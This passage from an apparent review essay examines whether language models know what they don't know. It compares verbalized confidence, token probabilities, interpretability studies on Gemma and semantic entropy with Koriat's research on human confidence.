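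Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* with 12,293 prompts about people and things. They stopped the model from attending to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They classed an error as associated, meaning it depended strongly on the subject, if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and otherwise as unassociated. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

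They then tried to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. For Llama, the AUROCs were:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

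Every signal separated unassociated errors well, but page views alone did nearly as well as the probes. For associated errors, the last two signals were no better than chance and the probes were only moderately better. Results for a second model, Mistral 7B, were similar.

Part of this result is unsurprising, given how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. Associated errors had to depend on the subject more than the average correct answer did, so a measure of attention to the subject was unlikely to mark them as errors. But they also disrupted the hidden states at the subject's name and at the last token, which they hadn't used for sorting. These disruptions affected correct answers and associated errors similarly, and unassociated errors less.

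Associated errors made up 14 per cent of responses about the most-viewed subjects, but only 1 per cent of those about the least-viewed. Even for the most-viewed subjects, though, 34 per cent of responses were unassociated errors, so a famous name doesn't guarantee that the model will recall anything relevant.

The pattern resembles Koriat's results with deceptive questions, but accessibility may not be the cause, because the subjects that produced associated errors were also more familiar. Either way, these signals don't work like a monitor that detects whether the correct answer is stored.

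Cheang and colleagues also tested whether Llama could learn to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. They trained it to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82 per cent of those that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28 per cent of those that had produced associated ones. It also declined 29.5 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly, so it was no more likely to decline a question that had produced an associated error than one it had got right. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for that kind to only 33 per cent.

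These findings can be reconciled with Gekhman and colleagues' evidence of hidden knowledge, because Gekhman and colleagues probed each question together with a proposed answer, whereas Cheang and colleagues probed only the prompt. A model's hidden states may contain little evidence that "Chicago" is wrong until the model has processed that word. Similarly, people can reject a name on a recognition test that they couldn't have ruled out before seeing it.

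## Is a model's stated confidence a readout of its token probabilities?

Verbalized confidence is what a model states, such as "90 per cent" or "highly likely", when asked how sure it is of an answer. Researchers calculate token-probability confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens as it wrote them. Verbalized confidence may just be a report of token-probability confidence. If so, the model would resemble Kelley and Lindsay's participants, who were more confident in answers that came to mind quickly.

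### Calculating confidence from tokens

Suppose a model answers the question about *Norma* with "Vincenzo Bellini", written as the three tokens "Vin", "cenzo" and "Bellini". It gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, each based on the text so far. The probability of the whole answer is the product:

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405

Each extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1, so long answers tend to score low. Length normalisation corrects for this by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities:

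(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ) = (−0.69 − 0.11 − 0.11) / 3 ≈ −0.30

Here n is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability of the *i*th token given everything before it. Raising *e* to the power of −0.30 gives 0.74, a typical probability per token. Normalising can change which answer looks more certain. If the model answers another question with the single token "Verdi" at a probability of 0.6, Verdi looks more certain without normalisation (0.6 against 0.405) and Bellini looks more certain with it (0.74 against 0.6). A drawback of normalisation is that tokens that only finish a spelling can raise the average. After "Vin", the token "cenzo" is likely regardless of how accurate the model is on opera questions.

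Both scores apply to a particular wording, but people usually want to know whether a claim is true. Suppose the model had a 0.4 probability of starting with "Bellini" instead. It would then name the right composer with a probability of 0.405 + 0.4 = 0.805, but the score for "Vincenzo Bellini" counts only one of the two wordings. Sampling many answers and grouping them by meaning gives an estimate of the total. That total is still the probability that the model will name Bellini, not the probability that Bellini is correct. A model that has learned a common mistake could give "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 when asked for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra.

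### Which measure is more accurate?

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording because each answer has a one-token label. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) summarises two later studies. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that verbalized confidence could be better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human feedback, though simply asking for it produced overconfidence. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2023) tested various ways of asking for confidence, and calibration remained poor.

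Those models are now long out of date. In newer ones, token probabilities have separated right answers from wrong ones better than verbalized confidence has, sometimes only slightly. Two studies from Google DeepMind tested Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions: Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, and Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. Cacioli tested the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. The AUROCs were:

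| Model | Verbalized confidence | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, study of how it computes confidence | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 27B, study of error correction | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Verbalized confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities. In the error-correction study, expected calibration error was 0.13 for verbalized confidence and 0.20 for token probabilities. This error is calculated by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its proportion of right answers.

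Gemma 3 4B did badly because it gave near-maximum confidence ratings to 97.7 per cent of its answers. Cacioli also measured how widely the model's probability was spread over the possible first tokens. A probe on the hidden state at the last answer token predicted correctness better than either the ratings or this spread, with an AUROC of 0.81, so the hidden state contained information about correctness that the ratings didn't convey.

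Cacioli also trained the model to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers had been right. The AUROC of its ratings rose to 0.77, but its accuracy fell from 57 to 50 per cent. Cacioli tried this modified procedure after the version planned in advance had failed. The result suggests that the link between a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities isn't fixed, although Cacioli compared the new ratings with token probabilities from before the training.

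### First-order and second-order confidence

A similar question about human decision-making is whether confidence comes from the same signal as the decision. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-evaluation of decision-making*, distinguish first-order models, in which one signal produces both, from second-order models, in which confidence depends on a partly separate signal.

Suppose someone has to say whether a cloud of dots is drifting left (−1) or right (+1), and the two are equally likely. They receive a signal, X_act, equal to the true direction plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. They choose right if the signal is above zero. If X_act is 0.3, the probability that this choice is correct is

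1 / (1 + e^(−2 × 0.3)) ≈ 0.65

In a first-order model, the person's confidence is 0.65. Confidence in this model can never fall below 0.5, because the person always chooses the direction that X_act favours.

In a second-order model, the person evaluates the choice using another signal, X_eval, with its own noise. Choices based on X_act are right 84 per cent of the time, so before considering X_eval the odds that this one is right are 5.3 to 1. If X_eval is −1.5, it multiplies those odds by e^(2 × −1.5), or about 0.05. The new odds are 0.26 to 1, a probability of 0.21, so the person now thinks they probably chose wrongly.

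On the first-order account, a language model's verbalized confidence is a readout of its token probabilities. On the second-order account, the model evaluates how well its finished answer fits the question, using signals partly separate from those that produced the answer. "Second-order" here describes how a system computes confidence, not whether that computation is also a higher-order representation.

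### Tracing confidence through Gemma

In the study of how Gemma computes confidence, the model first answered each question. It then received a new prompt containing the question, its answer, a line break and a list of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and the model then gave its rating.

The hidden state at the line break depends only on earlier text, so it can't reflect the request for a rating. If Gemma works out its confidence only when asked, changing that hidden state shouldn't affect the rating in any specific way. If Gemma has already evaluated the answer by then, the change should raise or lower the rating.

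Kumaran and colleagues tested this with five interventions:

1. Steering. They took 25 right answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 right answers that it had rated "No chance", and subtracted the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first. Adding this direction at the line break raised Gemma's ratings of other answers, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the final colon it was strongest later, in layers 30 to 35. At the token just after the line break, steering did nothing.
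2. Patching. They replaced the answer tokens with averages from other questions, which reduced ratings that had been high to the lowest class. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break, in layer 25 alone, recovered 24 per cent of the lost confidence. Restoring the next token recovered none.
3. Noising. They replaced the hidden state at the line break with an average. This partly disrupted the ratings, so the line break matters but isn't the only route.
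4. Swapping. They moved the line break's hidden state from one question to another. A state from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had less effect, so the state carries information about confidence as well as the content of a particular answer.
5. Attention blocking. They stopped some tokens from using information from others, with a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. Blocking the line break from the answer changed about 20 per cent of ratings, mostly in layers 22 to 28. Blocking the final colon from the line break changed about 21 per cent, in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the final colon from the question and answer changed only about 10 per cent, no more than a control.

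These results suggest that information about confidence passes from the answer to the line break and then to the report. This route doesn't carry all of it. With the longer prompt, blocking all later tokens from using the answer changed 70 per cent of ratings, and blocking all of them except the line break still changed 40 per cent.

The researchers found that the line break played a similar role in Qwen 2.5 7B, tested on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before it answers. But adding noise at the line break had no effect in Magistral, perhaps because information about confidence was also present throughout the written reasoning.

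Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models evaluate their answers automatically as they write them. The experiments don't quite establish this, because Gemma was reading its answer in a new prompt. The researchers argue that its hidden states would be the same as when it wrote the answer, but that holds only if all the earlier text is also the same. The new prompt began with an introduction to a question and an answer that the model had given before, and this introduction might itself trigger an evaluation.

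#### How much do token probabilities explain?

To test the first-order account, Kumaran and colleagues summarised each answer's token probabilities in six ways: the mean, lowest, highest and variance of the logarithms, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these explained 10 per cent of the variance in verbalized confidence, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.32. The hidden state at the line break explained a further 38 per cent. (Another of their analyses, with different settings, gives about 75 per cent for the hidden state alone, so the exact share depends on the method.)

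They also intervened at the colon just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for its first answer token. Steering, patching and noising there had no effect on the ratings. They argue that these interventions should have changed the ratings if verbalized confidence were a readout of the signals that produced the answer.

This null result counts against a readout from the colon alone, but it doesn't rule out a rating based on how predictable the answer seems when the model rereads it. In a three-token answer, the model computes only the first token's probability at the colon, and computes the other two at the answer tokens. The answer was also already in the prompt, so a change at the colon couldn't alter it, and later layers could still recompute how predictable it was.

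### What else could the ratings reflect?

The 38 per cent shows that the ratings are associated with something besides those six summaries, but not that this extra information is about whether the answer is right. If a model reported its token-probability confidence but added 20 points whenever the question was about films, the topic would explain a lot of the variance in its ratings without making them more accurate. In Gemma, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the ratings did.

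The comparison is also uneven because it sets six numbers against a hidden state of 5,376 numbers, where a probe can find much besides an evaluation of the answer.

Some of the extra variance may come from a bias towards answers the model has already chosen. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) found this bias in models' confidence, and it made them less likely to change their answers when given contrary advice. A confidence signal can therefore be misleading even if it is separate from the signal that produced the answer.

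Familiarity might also explain the ratings, if Gemma rates answers about famous people higher whether or not the answers are right. The hidden state at the colon before the answer offers a rough check, because by then the model has processed the question but not the answer. It explained about 20 per cent of the variance in ratings, compared with about 75 per cent at the line break. Familiarity with the question is therefore probably not the main source of the ratings, at least in a form that a simple probe can detect. The main source could still be familiarity with the answer, or a general association between the question and the answer. "Sydney" is a familiar name closely associated with Australia, so if Gemma evaluates how well an answer fits the question, it could easily rate "Sydney" highly.

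Even a perfect match between verbalized confidence and token probability wouldn't show that a model can detect its memory traces. A token's probability is a product of retrieval (the P in the accessibility model's chain, S → P → J), so a model that reported it would be judging by how easily the answer came. Evaluating the finished answer is also indirect, because retrieval has already produced that answer. First-order and second-order accounts therefore differ in which products of retrieval they think the judgment uses, and cue-based theories are compatible with either account.

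### Components that inflate confidence

Some of the mismatch between stated confidence and correctness may arise late in the network, as the model prepares its report. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components responsible in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the right one and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

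They measured the model's inclination towards a high rating as

L = mean score for high numbers − mean score for low numbers

where the scores are those the model computes before turning them into probabilities. The high numbers ran from 70 to 99 and the low ones from 0 to 30. Changes in L correlated 0.82 with changes in the stated rating in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama.

Replacing the model's wrong answer with the right one sometimes lowered L sharply, which means the model had been more confident in the wrong answer. A first-order account predicts this, since a model usually gives its own answer a higher probability than the alternatives. But in other cases the right answer raised L sharply, which is hard to explain if the rating is just a readout of token probabilities, because the model had given the wrong answer a higher probability when it wrote it.

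Zhao and colleagues used the first kind of case to find the components that inflate confidence. For each connection in the network, they multiplied the change in its signal between the two prompts by L's sensitivity to that signal. The most important components were mostly in the middle and late layers. In Qwen, eight of the top ten for one set of questions were also in the top ten for the other two sets. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6 per cent of the total, cut L by 74 to 79 per cent across the two models on two sets of questions.

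Adjusting the top ten components also improved calibration on a full set of questions. Expected calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen with the best steering strength. Replacing the components' activations with an average reduced the error in Llama from 0.57 to 0.02. Llama's Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), fell from 0.50 to 0.16.

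But good calibration is possible without any resolution. A model that answers a fifth of the questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 20 per cent has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Llama's scores could therefore come largely from lower ratings for all answers. An AUROC for the adjusted ratings would show whether they were also better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

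### Can the model notice and correct its mistakes?

The study of error correction tested whether the signal at the line break does anything besides produce ratings. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, got 75.5 per cent right, and rated its confidence. It then received each answer again, labelled it right or wrong, and gave a second answer. It labelled 98 per cent of its right answers as right, but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones. Its second answers were right 79.2 per cent of the time.

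Gemma rejects some of its own answers, but this doesn't show that it has a second-order signal. Kumaran and colleagues argue that a purely first-order system can't conclude that it has made an error, because the answer it chose is by definition the one it favours most. This is true of the person watching the dots, who has only two options. But with an open question, the favoured answer might have a probability of only 0.2, and a system that read off this number would rightly conclude that it was probably wrong. Choosing the most likely token at each step also doesn't always produce the most likely whole answer, so the answer a model gives may not be the one it favours most.

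Better evidence comes from which wrong answers Gemma rejected. Among wrong answers, token probabilities predicted its rejections no better than chance (AUROC 0.48), while verbalized confidence predicted them fairly well (0.74). So Gemma wasn't simply rejecting the answers it had been least likely to write. But its confidence ratings and rejections are both judgments of the same question and answer, so a misleading cue could affect both, which would also make one predict the other.

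Gemma also judged answers the researchers had supplied. It separated right answers from implausible wrong ones much better than from plausible wrong ones (d′ of 5.08 and 2.57), and did worst with its own mistakes (1.67). A model's mistakes are usually answers it finds plausible, so they should be the hardest for it to detect.

On 856 questions, Gemma changed a wrong answer, and about a third of the new answers were right. A probe of the hidden state at the line break weakly predicted which ones (AUROC 0.61), but Gemma's ratings and token probabilities did not. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.77. Because some questions are easier to correct than others, the researchers allowed for an estimate of how reliably Gemma could answer each question, and its probe still helped.

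One explanation is that reading the wrong answer brings the right one to mind. A person who has said "Sydney" might think of "Canberra" and realise it fits better. Similarly, a model's hidden state would contain traces of the right answer, and the model could judge its first answer by comparing the two, without a separate detector of stored facts.

Disrupting the answer tokens nearly eliminated Gemma's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, lowering d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line break's hidden state in layer 30 brought d′ back to 0.89. But removing the information at the line break alone had no effect. In some layers, removing it at both the line break and the last answer token did more harm than disrupting the last answer token alone, which suggests that the two positions carry overlapping information.

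### Does confidence affect whether a model answers?

A rating could reflect a real evaluation without influencing what the model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested for such an influence by giving four models 1,000 difficult, four-option factual questions. The models answered every question once, and the researchers recorded both measures of confidence. The models then saw the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

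GPT-4o abstained on 57 per cent of the questions. It answered 69 per cent of the rest correctly, compared with 64 per cent of all the questions when it had to answer every one. It abstained more often when its confidence, measured earlier from its token probabilities, was lower. At a confidence of about 77 per cent, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. This confidence predicted whether it would abstain much better than the difficulty of the question did.

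The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B at the last token before its answer. Without steering, it abstained on about 28 per cent of questions. Strong steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and strong steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7 per cent. The researchers take this as evidence that confidence causes the decision. However, they built the steering direction by comparing questions where Gemma strongly favoured an answer over abstaining with questions where it did so only weakly. Adding that direction might have made Gemma favour abstaining less, without changing any general sense of confidence.

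They attribute 67 per cent of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the other options. But the model chooses from those same probabilities, so anything that made it answer more often would involve such a shift.

Verbalized confidence gives more direct evidence on whether token probabilities fully account for a model's confidence. In all four models, it helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for token-probability confidence, although it was a poorer guide to whether the answer was right. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Kumaran and colleagues say this is consistent with a second-order account but doesn't by itself establish one.

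The experiment also complicates the null result from the study with open questions. With multiple-choice questions, the hidden state just before the answer explained 39 per cent of the variance in Gemma's verbalized confidence and 58 per cent of the variance in its token-probability confidence. The hidden state at the end of the question, before the options appeared, explained almost none of either. The results of the two studies probably differ because a multiple-choice prompt shows the model the possible answers, so it can evaluate them before choosing, whereas with an open question it has no answer to evaluate until it has written one.

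If a model had a monitor like Hart's, we would expect its hidden state to contain information about correctness that influences abstention independently of either measure of confidence. Once both measures were accounted for, the remaining information about correctness in Gemma's hidden state predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, which is close to chance.

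## Does agreement among sampled answers measure how accessible an answer is?

Someone who gives the same answer every time they hear a question probably knows the answer. Researchers can check a language model for this kind of agreement by asking it the same question repeatedly, and many use how often its answers agree as a measure of its confidence. Koriat proposed a similar idea about people, that confidence itself depends on agreement.

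### Koriat's self-consistency model

Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, describes how people might choose between two answers. They bring a handful of considerations to mind, such as facts, associations and hunches. Each consideration favours one answer, and people pick the answer that most of them favour. Their confidence then depends on how far the considerations agree, whatever their content. Koriat's index of agreement is

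agreement = 1 − √(pq)

where p is the share of considerations that favour the chosen answer and q is the share that favour the other. Suppose someone thinks of seven considerations when choosing between Sydney and Canberra as the capital of Australia. If six favour Sydney, the index is 1 − √(0.857 × 0.143) ≈ 0.65. If only four do, it is 0.51, close to its minimum of 0.5. If all seven do, it is 1.

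The model predicts that people who pick the less popular answer will feel less sure of it, if everyone draws on much the same pool of considerations. Suppose 70 per cent of the pool favours Sydney and the rest favours Canberra. Someone who draws seven considerations at random has a 33 per cent chance that at least six will favour Sydney, but only a 0.4 per cent chance that at least six will favour Canberra. Most people who choose Canberra will therefore do so by a narrow margin.

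Koriat tested this prediction with 41 people and 105 general-knowledge questions, including many deceptive ones. Confidence averaged 70.9 per cent for the more popular answers and 64.6 per cent for the less popular ones. The same pattern appeared within individuals when three students matched foreign words to their English meanings, answering the same 84 questions 20 times each. All three were 2 to 6 points more confident when they gave the answer they chose more often.

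People tended to be more confident in the popular answer even when it was wrong. The gamma correlation between confidence and correctness averaged .47 on questions that most people got right and −.24 on questions that most people got wrong. The negative value means that on those questions, people tended to be surer of their wrong answers than of their right ones.

Koriat (2024) concludes that confidence monitors how reliable a choice is, and only indirectly whether it is accurate. The calibration data support this less clearly. On 36 of the general-knowledge questions, confidence was 12.4 points higher than accuracy and 12.8 points lower than the rate at which people repeated their answers in a second session. Koriat suggests that people may have remembered their first answers, which would have raised that rate. Confidence was only 3.4 points lower than the proportion of answers that matched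 the majority's choice.

None of these experiments measured the considerations directly. Koriat inferred the agreement among them from how often people gave the same answer, so people might also be more confident in a popular answer simply because it is more familiar.

### From sampled answers to semantic entropy

A language model can give different answers to the same question because the program usually picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. The simplest measure of sampling consistency is the proportion of samples that give the most common answer. Semantic entropy uses all the answers and measures how widely they spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculate it in three steps:

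1. Sampling. They draw ten answers to the question.
2. Grouping. They use another language model to check whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question. If they do, the answers go into the same group.
3. Entropy. They calculate

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

In the simplest version, pₖ is the proportion of samples in the *k*th group. Another version weights the groups by the probabilities of their tokens, and the two perform about equally well.

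Suppose a model gives these ten answers when asked who composed *Norma*:

| Meaning | Wordings | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Bellini | "Bellini" (2), "Vincenzo Bellini" (2), "It was Bellini" (1), "Bellini composed it" (1) | 0.6 |
| Verdi | "Verdi" (2), "Giuseppe Verdi" (1) | 0.3 |
| Puccini | "Puccini" (1) | 0.1 |

The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing, and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 if each meant something different.

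Entropy over exact wordings treats "Bellini" and "Vincenzo Bellini" as different answers. The table has seven wordings, three used twice and four used once, so the entropy is 1.89. If the model named Mozart in all ten answers to another question but phrased each one differently, the entropy over wordings would be 2.30, and the model would seem less certain about Mozart than about *Norma*. Semantic entropy is 0 for Mozart and 0.90 for *Norma*, which is the correct order.

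Grouping the answers can also go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a television service was launched, some answers gave only the year, 1998, and others the full date, 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in different groups and treated the model as uncertain.

### How well does it detect wrong answers?

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. Averaged over the 30 combinations, these were the AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones:

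| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings, from token probabilities | 0.691 |
| Probe trained to predict correctness | 0.687 |

In the second method, the researchers showed the model a list of its own sampled answers, along with some solved examples, and asked whether its main answer was true. The list showed how much the answers agreed, but the model's judgments were still less accurate than a calculation from the same kind of evidence. This method improved with model size, so the gap may be smaller in current models.

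Later results are more mixed. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) still calls semantic entropy state of the art, but proposes a way to estimate it with less computation. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) reports that a method using only the highest token probabilities in sampled answers beat existing methods, without grouping the answers by meaning. If that result holds up, grouping matters less than the first study suggested.

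*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compared confidence measures on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. On one set of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 and verbalized confidence 0.60. On another, the scores were 0.54 and 0.47, each with a margin of error of about 0.04, so neither was clearly better than chance. The model seems to have answered only a few per cent of the second set correctly, which left few correct answers for any measure to distinguish from wrong ones. On that set, verbalized confidence was better calibrated than semantic entropy, with an expected calibration error of 0.34 against 0.57.

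The usual complaint about measuring agreement is that it takes too much computation. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that it requires about ten full answers per question, plus a number of comparisons that can grow with the square of the number of answers. Checking every pair of ten answers in both directions takes 90 comparisons. There is also little settled theory for choosing between methods, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes research on uncertainty in language models as "still largely heuristic".

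### Errors that the model repeats

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" nine times and "Canberra" once when asked for the capital of Australia. Its semantic entropy is 0.33, much lower than the 0.90 for *Norma*, even though it usually gets the question about *Norma* right and this one wrong. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out that the measure depends only on the model's own distribution of answers. Two questions with the same distribution therefore get the same score, whether or not the model's usual answers are true.

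Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit. They designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. The method isn't meant to detect errors that a model repeats because its training text contained a common misconception. Some later work drops this qualification. *HalluScan* (2026), for example, takes low semantic entropy as "suggesting factual grounding", which the Sydney example contradicts.

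How much this matters depends on how often models repeat their errors. Farquhar and colleagues argue that arbitrary errors must be common, because semantic entropy outperformed methods that can also detect other kinds of error. Fu and colleagues' test, with 16 samples per question, also suggests that they are common. Qwen2.5 7B got 1,149 questions wrong in every sample, but it gave the same wrong answer more than 60 per cent of the time on only 60 of them. However, its judgments that it could answer were highest when its errors were most consistent.

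Cacioli drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B. The model got 48 per cent of the questions right every time and 36 per cent wrong every time. These figures show a sharp split between questions, but not how often the model repeated the same error, because ten wrong answers could all be the same or all be different. Both models are also small. Stronger models correctly answer more of the questions to which weaker models give varying answers, so repeated misconceptions could make up a larger share of their remaining errors.

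Disagreement can mislead as well, because a model may have stored a fact that it rarely or never produces, as Gekhman and colleagues' work on hidden knowledge suggests. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* takes incompatible answers to mean that a model has no stable underlying belief, but high semantic entropy shows only that the model doesn't reliably retrieve one answer, not whether it has stored one.

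### Agreement is not the amount that comes to mind

Agreement among sampled answers differs from accessibility, which is the amount of information that comes to mind. In Koriat's accessibility model, feelings of knowing are based on that amount. If a question about an opera brings Bellini, Verdi, Puccini and Rossini to mind, accessibility is high and agreement is low. Koriat's five-second experiment suggested that quick feelings of knowing depend little on agreement.

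Koriat found that both agreement and the number of clues that come to mind affect confidence in a chosen answer. Across 104 questions, confidence in the popular answer and in the unpopular one rose together, with a correlation of .69. If only agreement mattered, dissenters should have been least sure on the questions where people were surest of the popular answer. Some questions made people confident whichever answer they chose, which Koriat attributes to the number of clues those questions brought to mind.

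He compares the two influences to the variance and the size of a statistical sample. If seven considerations split six to one, their index of agreement is 0.65, the same as for 70 considerations that split 60 to 10, but the larger sample is stronger evidence. Semantic entropy has no counterpart to this second influence because the researcher fixes the number of samples at ten for every question. A model with plenty of relevant information about a composer can therefore get the same score as one with almost none.

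The form of the question also affects semantic entropy. Answers to a yes-or-no question can have only two meanings, so the entropy can't exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A model that knows nothing and guesses "yes" half the time therefore scores as more certain than the model that names Bellini six times out of ten. Comparing entropy across different kinds of question partly measures how many answers each kind allows.

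Semantic entropy is thus closer to self-consistency in Koriat's model than to accessibility, since both measure agreement, whether or not the answers are true. But Koriat's samples are considerations that come to mind before a person has chosen, whereas a language model's samples are finished answers. These are more like the 20 attempts of the students who matched foreign words. Koriat counted how often each student gave the same answer, and the students separately rated their confidence. The two measures were distinct but related, with correlations of .50, .44 and .79.

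Semantic entropy corresponds to Koriat's count, not to the students' ratings. The researcher draws the samples, another model groups them, and a formula turns the groups into a number. The model starts each answer from the original prompt, with no record of the others. Farquhar and colleagues describe the gap between information and judgment when they write that models "just don't know they know what they don't know". Semantic entropy isn't a judgment the model makes unless something inside the model tracks the same quantity and influences what it says or does.

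Answers also vary for different reasons in people and in language models. Koriat assumes that different considerations come to mind on different occasions. A language model given the same prompt computes the same hidden states each time, up to the first token that the program picks at random. The amount of randomness depends on a setting called temperature, which divides the model's scores before they become probabilities. Suppose for simplicity that each composer's name is a single token and the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Halving the temperature changes them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.59. At a temperature near zero, the model would almost always output "Bellini". Farquhar and colleagues found that their method wasn't particularly sensitive to the details of sampling, so changing the settings may not alter how questions rank by entropy. But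 a particular entropy value can only be interpreted together with the settings that produced it.

### Can a single pass carry the same information?

Because all ten samples start from the same hidden states, those states might already contain information about how much the answers will vary. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. For each question, they saved a hidden state from one answer generated by choosing the most likely tokens, then sampled ten more answers and calculated their semantic entropy. They trained a probe to predict from the hidden state whether the entropy was high or low. This training needs no answer key because it uses only the model's own answers.

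Applied at the end of the answer, the probes predicted whether entropy was high or low with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and questions. They did only slightly worse at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

Part of this success is unsurprising, because the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt determines the probabilities of the first answer token, and in short answers that token often settles the meaning. The form of the question also helped. For Llama 2 7B, the scores on biomedical questions were very high even in early layers. Kossen and colleagues think the probe was probably recognising yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy.

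They also tested whether the probe's estimates would change with entropy when the question stayed the same. They gave Llama 2 7B trivia questions with a passage that made the answer easy to work out. Accuracy rose from 26 to 78 per cent, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training had included no such passages. If the probe had detected only the question's topic, its estimates wouldn't have changed. But adding any passage alters the hidden states, so a passage that didn't contain the answer would be a useful control.

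The probes could also predict errors. On question sets outside their training data, they did this better than probes trained directly on correctness in all the models tested. For short answers from the three smallest models, their AUROC was 0.08 to 0.11 higher. On question sets they had been trained on, the two kinds of probe did about equally well. One explanation Kossen and colleagues offer is that a correctness probe learns which topics a model is good at, which doesn't transfer to new questions, whereas uncertainty is a property of the model itself.

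Methods that drew ten samples still detected errors better than either kind of probe, so a linear probe on one hidden state recovers only part of the information that sampling provides. As with other probes, these results don't show that the model uses what the probes recover.

### Training a model to state it

Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to include the information in its own reports. The target confidence was 5 per cent if none of the ten sampled answers was right, 95 per cent if all were, and in between otherwise. Cacioli registered the procedure and the criteria for success before collecting the data.

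The planned version failed. Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions for which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.55 to 0.51, and its accuracy on trivia fell by nearly 8 percentage points. Under the registered rules, the project should have stopped there.

Cacioli traces the failure to the filter. Nearly all the remaining questions had a target of 95 per cent, so the model could do well in training by giving high confidence every time. The second version, which Cacioli labels exploratory, restored the other 893 questions and raised AUROC to 0.77. When Cacioli shuffled the targets among the questions, AUROC was only 0.50, so practice at stating numbers can't explain the improvement.

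The model gave almost only two confidence levels rather than using a graded scale. On 1,000 new questions, it gave 5 per cent confidence 494 times, and 22 per cent of those answers were right. It gave 95 per cent confidence 498 times, and 77 per cent of those were right. The training targets were nearly as polarised, since the model had got most questions either always right or always wrong. On multiple-choice questions from another benchmark, AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62, and the training had also changed how the model set out its answers.

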